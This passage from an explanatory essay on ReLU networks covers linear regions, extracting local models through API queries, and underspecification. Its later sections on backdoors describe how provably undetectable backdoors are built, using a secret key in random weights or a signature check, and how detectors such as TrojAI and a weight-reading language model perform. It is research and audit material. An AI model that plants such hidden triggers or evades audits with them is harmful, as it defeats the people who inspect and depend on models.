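Both neurons are active at (1, 1), so the local linear model there is 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5. It applies wherever both neurons' sums are positive, so wherever 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 > 0 and x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 > 0. In a deeper network, every hidden neuron adds one such inequality, because a later neuron's sum is also a linear formula as long as no earlier neuron switches on or off. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses this to prove that the inputs with a given activation pattern form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it.

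Some of the inequalities are redundant. The deeper network F from earlier applies one more ReLU, neuron C, to the output of f. Where the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, C's sum is 3(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 0.5. This is positive whenever the first neuron is active, so C's inequality follows from the first neuron's. Chu and colleagues remove such inequalities and use the coefficients of the rest to explain why an input belongs to its region.

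Their method, OpenBox, goes through the training examples and lists a new region whenever an example has a new activation pattern. The unwrapping method of Sudjianto and colleagues does the same. The complete list of regions would be equivalent to the network, but both methods collect only the regions that contain training data. If a new input falls outside these regions, we can calculate its local linear model when we encounter it. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour away from the training data would still have to think of an input that produces it first.

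### Every region on a two-dimensional slice

Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, find all the regions on a flat slice through the input space, including those without data. The slice is usually part of the plane through three chosen images. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a polygon on the plane. The boundaries of the first-layer neurons cross it as straight lines, if they cross it at all.
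2. Find every point where these lines meet each other or the polygon's edges, and connect neighbouring points along each line. The result is a graph.
3. Start from an edge of the polygon and find the shortest path through the graph that closes a loop. The loop encloses one region. Continue from the loop's other edges, following each interior edge twice because it borders two regions.
4. Inside each region, write the sums of the next layer's neurons as linear formulas. Their boundaries are straight lines there, so steps 2 and 3 apply again.
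5. After the last hidden layer, treat the output as one more neuron. Its boundary is the decision boundary.

The first-layer lines of the network F divide the plane into four regions. In the region where neither first-layer neuron is active, C's sum is always 0.5, so C has no boundary there. Where only the first neuron is active, C's sum is 6x₁ − 3x₂ + 3.5. This is zero on the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 1.17, but the region contains only points below x₂ = 2x₁ + 1, so we discard the line. C's boundary cuts each of the other two regions in two, which makes six regions in total. The two cuts form the V from the first section.

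Working on a slice keeps the number of regions manageable. SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a network with about 8,000 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. It took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Humayun and colleagues replaced some of VGG16's max pooling with averaging, so these are not exactly the regions of the standard network.

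The method can also produce images that lie exactly on the decision boundary. For a network trained on pictures of clothes, images on the boundary between tops and trousers had features of both, as we would hope. For a network trained on handwritten digits, some images on the boundary between 2 and 3 were clearly 3s, so the boundary was in the wrong place, and the network classified one real 3 on the slice as a 2. A slice contains only blends of the three images that define it, so even if the boundary looks right there, it may be wrong elsewhere.

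### One local linear model from queries alone

Someone who doesn't know a network's weights can still find its local linear model at one input. Small steps along each coordinate of the input give the slope, but one of them may cross into another region undetected. Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019) solve this problem with one additional query in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*.

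Their method, OpenAPI, works on networks that return a probability for each class. As with language models, the probabilities give the difference between two classes' raw outputs, which is linear within a region. For a network with d inputs, the formula for this difference has d + 1 unknowns: d coefficients and a constant. Queries at d + 1 random points give d + 1 equations, which almost always have a solution, even if the points come from different regions and the solution is wrong. OpenAPI therefore uses d + 2 points, so that the equations have a solution if all the points follow the same linear formula and almost certainly contradict each other if they don't.

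Suppose the example network classifies inputs into two classes and f is the difference between their raw outputs. At (1, 1), (1.5, 1) and (1, 1.5), f is 4.5, 6.5 and 1. The linear formula that fits these values is 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5. At a fourth point, (0.2, 0.6), the formula gives 4.1, but f is 2.9 because the second neuron is inactive there. No formula of this form fits all four points, so we try again closer to (1, 1). At (0.6, 0.8), the formula and f are both 4.3, so we accept the formula.

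OpenAPI draws its points from a box around the input. If the equations contradict each other, it halves the width of the box and draws a new set. Cong and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images of digits and 1,000 of clothes, using networks with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 neurons. Every accepted set of points lay in the same region as the image. The method took 10.8 rounds on average for digits and 10.3 for clothes. At 785 new queries per round, that is about 8,500 queries per digit image and 8,100 per clothing image, over 90% of them in rounds that failed.

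A fixed small step would take fewer queries, but no single step size suits every image. A competing method that used steps of 0.0001, on pixel values from 0 to 1, still crossed a boundary for 0.5% of the clothing images and 1% of the digit images. With much smaller steps, rounding errors spoiled the results.

OpenAPI would have trouble with a service that accepts only whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255. The box initially extends 1 from the image in each direction, which is the full range of a pixel. By the tenth round, it extends only 1/512, about half of one brightness level, so the original image is the only valid one in the box.

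The method also doesn't recover the neurons' weights. At (1, 1), it finds the slope (4, −7), which is the sum of two neurons' contributions. Infinitely many pairs of neurons could produce that sum.

### How many examples share a region

The number of examples in a region depends heavily on the size of the network. Chu and colleagues trained networks with only ten hidden neurons on 8,000 pictures of clothes. The training images fell into 78 regions in a network that distinguished boots from bags, and 23 in one that distinguished coats from pullovers. Constraining the weights to be non-negative and mostly zero reduced these numbers to 3 and 18.

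In the constrained network for coats and pullovers, a single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images. Chu and colleagues suggest that the network puts a few difficult images in other regions so that one linear model can separate the rest. I think their figures support a simpler explanation, that most of the network's advantage over ordinary logistic regression came from finding a better linear model rather than from having several. The main region's model classified 89.4% of its images correctly, so it would be right on at least 88% of all 8,000. Logistic regression, which is also a linear model, got 84.7% right.

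Sudjianto and colleagues used larger networks, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons for house prices and four of 40 for the other datasets:

| Data | Inputs | Training examples (approx.) | Regions with training data | Regions with only one example or one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | 1 | 1,600 | 64 | – |
| Two concentric circles | 2 | 1,600 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 13 | 400 | 155 | 52.9% |
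| Credit risk | 35 | 7,900 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

The last column doesn't measure the same thing for every dataset. House prices are numbers, not classes, so 52.9% is the share of regions with a single house. For the circles and the credit data, the figure also includes regions with several examples of the same class. The credit network has 7,423 regions for about 7,900 applicants, so more than 6,900 regions must contain exactly one applicant.

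Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) found in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* that fewer than 1% of MNIST digit images shared a linear region with another image, even in simple networks.

Sudjianto and colleagues warn against interpreting the coefficients in regions with few examples. The coefficients still describe the network exactly in those regions, but there are too few examples to confirm them. If a region contains only one applicant and its linear model has 35 coefficients, many other linear models would fit that applicant equally well.

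### What merging does to accuracy

Sudjianto and colleagues deal with small regions by merging them. They group neighbouring regions whose local linear models have similar coefficients, and add any small group to the nearest large one. They then fit a new linear model to the training examples in each group. These are the average results on test data over 100 repetitions:

| Data | Measure | Original network | After merging | Linear models left |
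|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Two concentric circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| Credit risk | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

(AUC is the probability that a model gives a random example of one class a higher score than a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5.)

Merging made the predictions clearly worse for the wave and the circles, which are curved and need many straight pieces, but slightly better for credit risk. In one credit risk run, all 7,423 local models merged into a single logistic regression, so the task didn't need a deep network.

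In a larger case study, Sudjianto and colleagues predicted defaults on home loans with a network of two hidden layers of five neurons each. The training data fell into 62 regions, 14 of which had only one example or one class. Merging the regions into three raised the AUC on test data from 0.832 to 0.839. But elsewhere in the paper they report an AUC of 0.843 for the original network, which would mean that merging lowered it slightly.

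The merged models learn from the true labels, not the network's answers. If they do well, a simpler model can do the task, but the network may still work differently. Sudjianto and colleagues don't report how often the merged models agree with the network. The merged models shouldn't be relied on to investigate the network's mistakes, because refitting may have removed those mistakes.

Sattelberg and colleagues stayed closer to the original networks. They calculated the local linear models for the MNIST training images and sorted them into groups with similar coefficients, separately for each of the ten outputs. For each test image, they then replaced the network's local model with the average of the nearest group. These are the resulting accuracies:

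| Network | Original | 1 group per output | 10 groups | 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 96.0% | 86.8% | 92.3% | 95.5% |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1% | 67.7% | 86.4% | 97.0% |
| Inception | 99.1% | 9.7% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| ResNet | 98.9% | 14.3% | 81.7% | 93.8% |

Inception, a large image classifier, is useless with one group per output but gets 96.6% of the images right with ten groups per output. This suggests that its huge number of local models contains a lot of repetition. But ten groups for each of ten outputs allow 10¹⁰ combinations, and choosing the right one for a new image still requires running the whole network, so the result doesn't show that ten linear models could replace it. Sattelberg and colleagues caution that MNIST is close to a linear problem, so other data might give different results.

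### What the coefficients revealed

In the case studies, the coefficients were most informative when they showed which parts of an image a network relied on. Chu and colleagues' constrained network for telling boots from bags was 99.9% accurate on test images. Its coefficients showed that it recognized boots by the heel and ankle, and bags partly by the upper left corner, which a bag fills and a boot usually leaves empty. This explained one of its rare errors, in which it classified a boot with unusually strong features in that corner as a bag. The network's reliance on the corner can't be inferred from its test accuracy. A boot placed higher in the picture might also be classified as a bag, though Chu and colleagues didn't test this.

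The network for coats and pullovers made similar errors. It classified a pullover with a white collar and chest as a coat because it associated these features with coats. It classified a coat with a scattered mosaic pattern as a pullover because the pattern overlapped more of the pixels that counted towards pullovers.

Chu and colleagues tested whether the coefficients identified the important pixels by setting the most heavily weighted ones to zero in 600 images of each pair of classes. They did the same with pixels chosen by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to a network's outputs on altered copies of an input. Zeroing the pixels chosen by OpenBox changed the predictions more on average. We would expect this from exact coefficients, at least until the changes move the image into another region.

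In the home-loan network, the coefficients mostly matched what lenders already believed. A higher credit score lowered the predicted risk of default, and a larger loan relative to the value of the house raised it. A bank can check for regions where a coefficient has the wrong sign, for example where a better credit score would raise the predicted risk.

The three merged models showed more varied patterns. For the riskiest borrowers, the most important factor was whether they were already behind on payments. For the safest, it was whether the loan was made before or after the 2007 financial crisis. But Sudjianto and colleagues had refitted these models to the data, so the patterns are evidence about borrowers and not necessarily about the network.

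### Why the number of regions is misleading

The number of regions can overstate how complicated a network's function is, because neighbouring regions can have almost the same formula. Adding the term 0.001 ReLU(x₁ − 1) to the example network raises the number of regions from four to seven, but the output doesn't change for x₁ below 1 and changes by at most 0.001 for x₁ between 1 and 2. Still, researchers have often used the number of regions as a measure of complexity.

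Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested whether this matters in trained image classifiers. They followed 1,024 paths, each leading from a training image through slightly shifted copies of it and back. Along each path, they counted the regions and measured how far the outputs deviated from straight lines between neighbouring copies. The two measures were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 if the paths had the same order on both measures, ranged from −0.15 to 0.27 across networks and training settings.

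They also made the task harder by giving some training images random labels, which forces a network to learn a more irregular function. The deviation from straight lines increased on at least 99% of the paths. The number of regions increased on 78% to 100% of the paths in ResNet18 networks, but on almost none in VGG8 networks.

They also trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on data with 20% wrong labels. The deviation and the test error both peaked at the width where the network first fitted every training label. In wider networks, both fell, but the number of regions kept rising. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but computed smoother functions than some narrower ones.

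The architecture also affects the number of regions. On the same slice through the digit data, Humayun and colleagues found 318 regions in a fully connected network and 8,814 in a convolutional one with slightly fewer parameters. This is likely because a convolutional filter adds a boundary at every position.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the density of regions near data. Humayun and colleagues found more regions around test images when they also trained VGG11 on altered copies of its training images, and took this as a sign that the network would do better on new images. But Balestriero and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which fewer regions near the data seemed to be the better sign. The researchers trained a digit classifier until it made almost no errors on the training data, then continued for about 37 times as long. On one slice, half of the regions disappeared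 and nearly all the others moved to the decision boundary. The slopes around the training images became smaller, so small changes to an image had less effect on the output. Balestriero and colleagues connect this to greater robustness against images altered to fool the network.

Density near the data can still be useful if we measure it differently. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, add small random changes to the biases and calculate the average density of neuron boundaries near the inputs. They count a neuron's boundary only if a chain of active neurons connects that neuron to the output. They prove that this density gives an upper bound on how much the output varies over the data, which may explain the link with robustness. Because this is only an upper bound, a network can still have many regions and vary little, as the widest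 networks of Gamba and colleagues did.

### When a local linear model explains a prediction

For any single input, infinitely many linear formulas give the same output as the network. The network's local linear model also gives the same output as the network for every other input in the region. It therefore explains a prediction only if we can use it to predict what the network would do with inputs we care about.

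In the example network, the local model at (1, 1) is 4x₁ − 7x₂ + 7.5. If we raise x₂ to 1.5, the model correctly predicts an output of 1. If we lower x₂ to 0, it predicts 11.5, but the network outputs 9.5 because the second neuron switches off at x₂ = 0.5. Someone with the weights can calculate this switching point in advance. For a loan applicant who asks whether a higher credit score would have changed the decision, the distance to the next boundary may matter as much as the coefficient.

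A region's formula still explains predictions reasonably well across a boundary if the formula on the other side is similar. Sudjianto and colleagues tested this by applying each region's local model to the whole training set. In the home-loan network, the models of the 16 largest regions had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, and most of them did better on the whole set than in their own regions. Their coefficients therefore describe how the network treats most loans, and an applicant's credit score is a reasonable explanation of a prediction.

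In the network for the two circles, by contrast, the local models of the five largest regions had AUCs between 0.74 and 0.92 in their own regions but about 0.5 on the whole training set, no better than guessing. Each one describes a short piece of a curved boundary, so using it to explain a prediction only restates what the network does near that point. A person would explain the prediction by saying which circle the point belongs to, but none of the 530 formulas expresses this.

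## What does a test score leave out, and do the weights show it?

A test score measures how often a network is right on inputs like those in the test set. Networks with equal scores can disagree on a third or more of other inputs, and some networks behave in ways that almost no input triggers. All of this behaviour depends on the weights, but finding it there can range from easy to practically impossible.

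### Retrained copies and recovered copies

When Jagielski and colleagues trained their copies of a clothing classifier, they varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples to see how much a network's behaviour depends on chance. Besides test images and uniformly random inputs, they used adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify them. These are the shares of inputs on which copy and original agreed:

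| What the copy shared with the original | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order of examples | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Order of examples only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

The networks were about 90% accurate. When two of them disagree on a test image, at least one is wrong, so we would expect them to disagree mostly on difficult images. Nearly all of 90 trained networks gave the same answer on images in the more typical half of the test set, as ranked by the best measures of typicality. Random inputs are unlike anything the networks were trained on, and on these a copy that shared neither source of chance with the original disagreed with it 40% of the time.

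A copy with accurately recovered weights should have its decision boundaries in the same places as the original. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with copies of digit and photo classifiers that they had made by recovering most of the weights and retraining the rest. They built adversarial examples using only the copies, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 for digits and 0.03 for photos. Every example also fooled the original, even for the largest digit classifier, whose copy disagreed with it on 0.7% of test images.

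The 100% in this experiment and the 67.1% in the table are not directly comparable, because the networks learned from different data and the adversarial examples in the table came from the original, not from the copy. Adversarial examples often fool networks other than the one they were built for, so some would probably have worked with a retrained copy too.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

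In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on test data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet pictures, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. A trained ResNet-50 is piecewise linear because it consists of ReLUs, max pooling and linear steps.

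| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks' ImageNet scores did not predict which would do best on altered images. More surprisingly, even a score on a deliberately difficult test, ObjectNet, can hide large differences between networks. All 50 had almost the same accuracy on it, yet pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ImageNet. Some of that increase is inevitable, because networks that are usually wrong can be wrong in many different ways.

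A larger classifier first trained on 300 million other pictures did better, but its copies still disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet. The problem also occurs in networks that are not piecewise linear. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained six versions of a speech recognizer from the same starting weights. Their error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a more varied collection, where the version that had done best on the first recordings did worst.

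These experiments revealed the differences by testing more inputs. D'Amour and colleagues also analyse a case in which we can use the weights to choose the inputs. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. Two large networks with different random weights have nearly the same test error. But we can use one network's hidden weights to calculate a small shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples that network's error and hardly affects the other's. A tester without the weights would have no reason to try that shift.

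In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) found that networks with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in how many of their predictions can be proved robust. They compared ten digit classifiers that differed only in the seed and had an average accuracy of 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. For each of 100 test images, a program analysed each network's weights and tried to prove that no change of up to 0.007 per pixel could alter the predicted digit. It succeeded for 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 points across the ten networks.

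Chance in the choice of images doesn't explain this spread. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks' results on one half almost perfectly predicted their results on the other. However, a failed proof doesn't mean that an adversarial example exists. The program had a limit of five minutes per image, so some of the networks may only have been harder to analyse. Le and Cao don't name the activation function, but small ResNets like these normally use ReLU.

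### A network that outputs 0 for almost every input

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights as a puzzle and asked people to find out what it did. The network takes a short text as input and outputs 0 for almost every text, including "vegetable dog". It is a ReLU network and therefore piecewise linear, but its local linear model at nearly every input is the constant 0, so the slope doesn't show how to change the text to get a different output.

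Jane Street describes how a student named Alex solved the puzzle. He saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had built the network by hand. The last layer had 48 inputs in three groups of 16. The layer before it contained the same weights three times, with biases that went up by one from each group to the next. Alex worked out that these two layers compare 16 numbers with 16 fixed targets. If v is one of the numbers and x is its target, the layers calculate

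ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. At v = x + 2, for example, it is 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is positive only if all 16 numbers match.

The design resembles the network of Jagielski and colleagues that outputs zero outside a small box. That network compares the input directly in its first layer, but the puzzle's network makes its comparison at the end of about 2,500 linear layers with ReLUs in between. Alex could therefore read the 16 numbers he needed from the biases, but not a text that would produce them.

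He first tried to calculate the text. He wrote the network as a system of linear constraints, with a whole-number variable for each ReLU to record whether the neuron was active, and ran a solver on them. When the solver didn't finish, he simplified the network by merging neurons that only passed on a value or duplicated another neuron, and by removing ReLUs whose inputs could never be negative. This reduced about two million neurons to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. He then calculated the range of values that each neuron could take and switched to a solver for true-or-false variables. This solver reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000 in a day and then made no further progress.

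Alex concluded that the designer must have chosen a function that is hard to reverse. A hash function, which turns a text into a scrambled number of fixed length, was an obvious candidate. The layer widths supported this, because they followed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times, and he learned that common hash functions also work in repeated blocks. He ran some texts through the network and several hash programs. The values in the second-to-last layer matched the output of one of them, MD5.

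The match failed for texts of more than 32 characters. Alex spent two days matching neurons to the variables of the MD5 algorithm and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which stored the length of a long text incorrectly. Jane Street hadn't known about this bug. Tests would have revealed it only if they included long texts, and even then they wouldn't have shown the exact cause, which Alex could find from the weights.

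But the bug didn't help him find the text. MD5's designer intended trying texts to be the only way to get from a hash back to a text, and a random text has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of having the right hash. Alex succeeded because hints in the puzzle's description and code suggested two lower-case English words separated by a space. The 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words didn't include the answer, but the pairs from a longer list did. He no longer needed the network for this search, only its target hash and an ordinary MD5 program.

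### Signs of planted triggers

The puzzle network was obviously artificial. An attacker would instead hide a trigger, known as a backdoor or Trojan, in a network that otherwise works normally. The person looking for a backdoor usually doesn't know whether there is one.

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme called TrojAI on backdoors in trained networks. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways of finding them. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network. It is fast, and it works best on small networks when the investigator has similar networks for comparison. In large networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that sets off the suspicious behaviour. It takes much more computation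 but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as networks grew. The programme covered image classifiers, many of which are piecewise linear, and large language models, which are not.

Reese and colleagues also found what they call natural Trojans. For example, a network may learn to recognize cows partly by the grass around them, and an attacker can exploit this much like a planted trigger. So an auditor who finds a trigger can't conclude that somebody planted it.

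A statistical test for one kind of backdoor may miss another. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to avoid this by training a language model to answer questions about the weights of other networks, such as whether they have dead neurons. It learned from about 4,400 tiny Transformers, some with deliberate but harmless faults and none with backdoors. Kabra and colleagues then used its answers to calculate how suspicious a network was. They compared the resulting AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5, with that of two simple statistics:

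| Backdoor | Overall size of weights | Statistic of attention weights | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word in first position | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| As above, but trained to keep such statistics normal | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger word in last position | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weak backdoor that often fails | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic was slightly better on the kind of backdoor it was suited to, but no better than guessing on the last two kinds. The language model was never the worst by much, and its AUC for all four kinds together was 0.81.

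In a separate test with only first-position triggers, the language model's AUC was 0.93. It could detect 94% of the backdoored networks at a threshold that also flagged 20% of the clean ones. If backdoors are rare, most of the flagged networks would be clean. For example, among 10,000 networks of which 100 had backdoors, it would flag 94 backdoored networks and 1,980 clean ones. It also wouldn't identify the trigger. The networks had only about 2,000 parameters each and used GELU, so they were not piecewise linear. Kabra and colleagues regard scaling up to realistic sizes as the main open problem.

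### Backdoors that full access to the weights does not reveal

Some backdoors provably can't be found by better detection methods. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application with a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The researchers construct networks for which no efficient algorithm can tell whether the company planted a backdoor, even when the bank has all the weights and the training data.

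The paper gives two constructions, both with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed. The company follows the agreed training procedure but draws these weights from a slightly different distribution that depends on the key.

One construction uses ReLU, so it is piecewise linear. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which here means telling whether random-looking data vary more in one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. The other construction uses cosines, so it is not piecewise linear, but it is easier to follow. Each hidden neuron outputs cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is the list of its incoming weights. The company chooses a key k and draws the weights so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half for every neuron. If g·k is 3.5, adding k to the input moves the cosine forward by three and a half turns, which reverses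 its sign. Because this happens at every neuron, the weighted sum of their outputs also changes sign, and so does the decision. Finding the hidden pattern in the weights without the key would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the cosine version with ordinary scientific software, which shows that an attacker needs no special tools. Their statistical tests of the weights and outputs found no difference between clean and backdoored networks, but this adds little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because a better test might still find a difference. By default, their code also draws the weights from an approximation of the distribution that the proof requires.

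The proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, in which training also changes the hidden layer's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether similar backdoors are possible in those networks. In the cases the proof covers, the bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them. The bank could also add random noise to every application before classifying it, but only if it knew roughly how large the company's secret changes could be.

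Many attackers can't choose the weights and can only slip mislabelled examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this method can't give them the same protection. If a network can learn to recognize the triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training to get a trigger detector. If the triggers are too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either. Experiments on four language models, which are not piecewise linear, agreed with this. The defender in this argument doesn't need the backdoored network's weights, but does need examples of triggers, which the weights alone don't provide.

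Goldwasser and colleagues describe another backdoor that can be added to any network. It reacts only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. They prove that someone who can only query the network has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored network differs from the clean one. An outsider trying to recover the weights would therefore get the same answers from both networks and end up with the same copy, without the backdoor. The proof covers only queries. An auditor with the actual weights might notice the part that checks signatures, as Alex noticed the comparison in the last two layers of the puzzle.

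## Can a small trained network be fully explained from its weights?

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to predict the behaviour of AI systems from their internals, have fully explained a trained network with 10 weights. They think they have more or less explained one with 32, and have so far failed to explain one with 432. All three belong to ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that ARC trained on simple tasks and published as test cases. The weights are public, so they don't have to be recovered first.

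### The networks and their task

The three networks are trained to identify which position in a short list of numbers holds the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means they process one number at a time and use the same weights at every step. Each has a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which have no biases and whose outputs start at zero. At each step, every neuron receives the new number and the previous outputs of all the hidden neurons. After the last number, a linear output layer produces one output per position, and the position with the largest output is the network's answer.

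With d hidden neurons and n numbers, there are d weights on the new number, d² between hidden neurons and nd in the output layer. ARC measures accuracy on random numbers from a standard normal distribution:

| Numbers to read | Hidden neurons | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

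Reading ten numbers is like passing through ten layers that share their weights, with a new number entering at each layer. The networks are therefore piecewise linear, so everything in the earlier sections about activation patterns and linear regions applies to them.

### Two tests of an explanation

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does its task, meaning one deduced from the weights rather than inferred from sample runs. The estimate can be very crude. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, we can estimate its accuracy at 10% before looking at the weights.

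ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, and we then run the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the 100 inputs we checked and keeps the original estimate of 0 for the others. To raise the mechanistic estimate to 1, we would need to find out why the network always outputs 1.

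ARC's more practical test compares the squared error of a mechanistic estimate with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat on networks this small. Running the 432-weight network 1,000 times takes about three million multiplications, at about 2,900 per run, and typically gives its accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over several networks, such as copies with random noise added to the weights. ARC conjectures that, given the right explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling. The explanation might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, so passing this test wouldn't mean that anybody understood the network in the ordinary sense.

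The stricter test is surprise accounting, which measures how much about a network's behaviour still looks like a coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) defines the total as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Both are measured in bits. An outcome with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 carries ten. An explanation gains surprise whenever it relies on a check that could have come out differently.

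ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs. If each output had been a coin toss, this would carry 256 bits of surprise. ARC then considers three explanations, each of which adds to the one before:

| What we notice | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
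| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible inputs, so after the first observation each TRUE carries only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The last observation, that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, completes the explanation because either a statement or its negation is always true.

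ARC calls an explanation full if its total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that produced the behaviour. We know that this number is 23 for the circuit because ARC built the second half by copying and negating a random first half. We don't know the number for a trained network, and the only firm limit on it is the number of bits needed to store the weights.

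### The six regions of the 10-weight network

The smallest of the three networks takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden neurons, U and V. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one.

ARC starts by rescaling the neurons, which doesn't change any output, so that U's weight on the new number is 1 and V's is −1. After the first number, U outputs ReLU(x₁) and V outputs ReLU(−x₁). One of the two is always zero. After the second number, the outputs are

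U = ReLU(x₂ − a ReLU(x₁) + b ReLU(−x₁))

V = ReLU(−x₂ + c ReLU(x₁) − d ReLU(−x₁)).

In the trained network, a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. The answer depends only on D, the output for position 2 minus the output for position 1. This difference is D = −pU + qV, where p and q are positive because of the signs of the output weights. The network answers "position 1" if D is negative, which is correct if x₂ is larger than x₁.

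We can now list every linear region. The formulas change where x₁ changes sign and where U or V switches on or off:

| x₁ | x₂ | Active neurons | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above cx₁ | U | p(ax₁ − x₂) |
| positive | between ax₁ and cx₁ | U and V | (pa + qc)x₁ − (p + q)x₂ |
| positive | below ax₁ | V | q(cx₁ − x₂) |
| negative | above dx₁ | U | p(bx₁ − x₂) |
| negative | between bx₁ and dx₁ | U and V | (pb + qd)x₁ − (p + q)x₂ |
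| negative | below bx₁ | V | q(dx₁ − x₂) |

In the four regions with only one active neuron, the network is always right. In the top row, for example, x₂ is above cx₁, and c is at least 1, so x₂ is the larger number. Since a is at most 1, ax₁ is also smaller than x₂, so D is negative, as it should be. The other three rows work the same way. The exact weights don't matter here as long as a, b, c and d are on the right side of 1.

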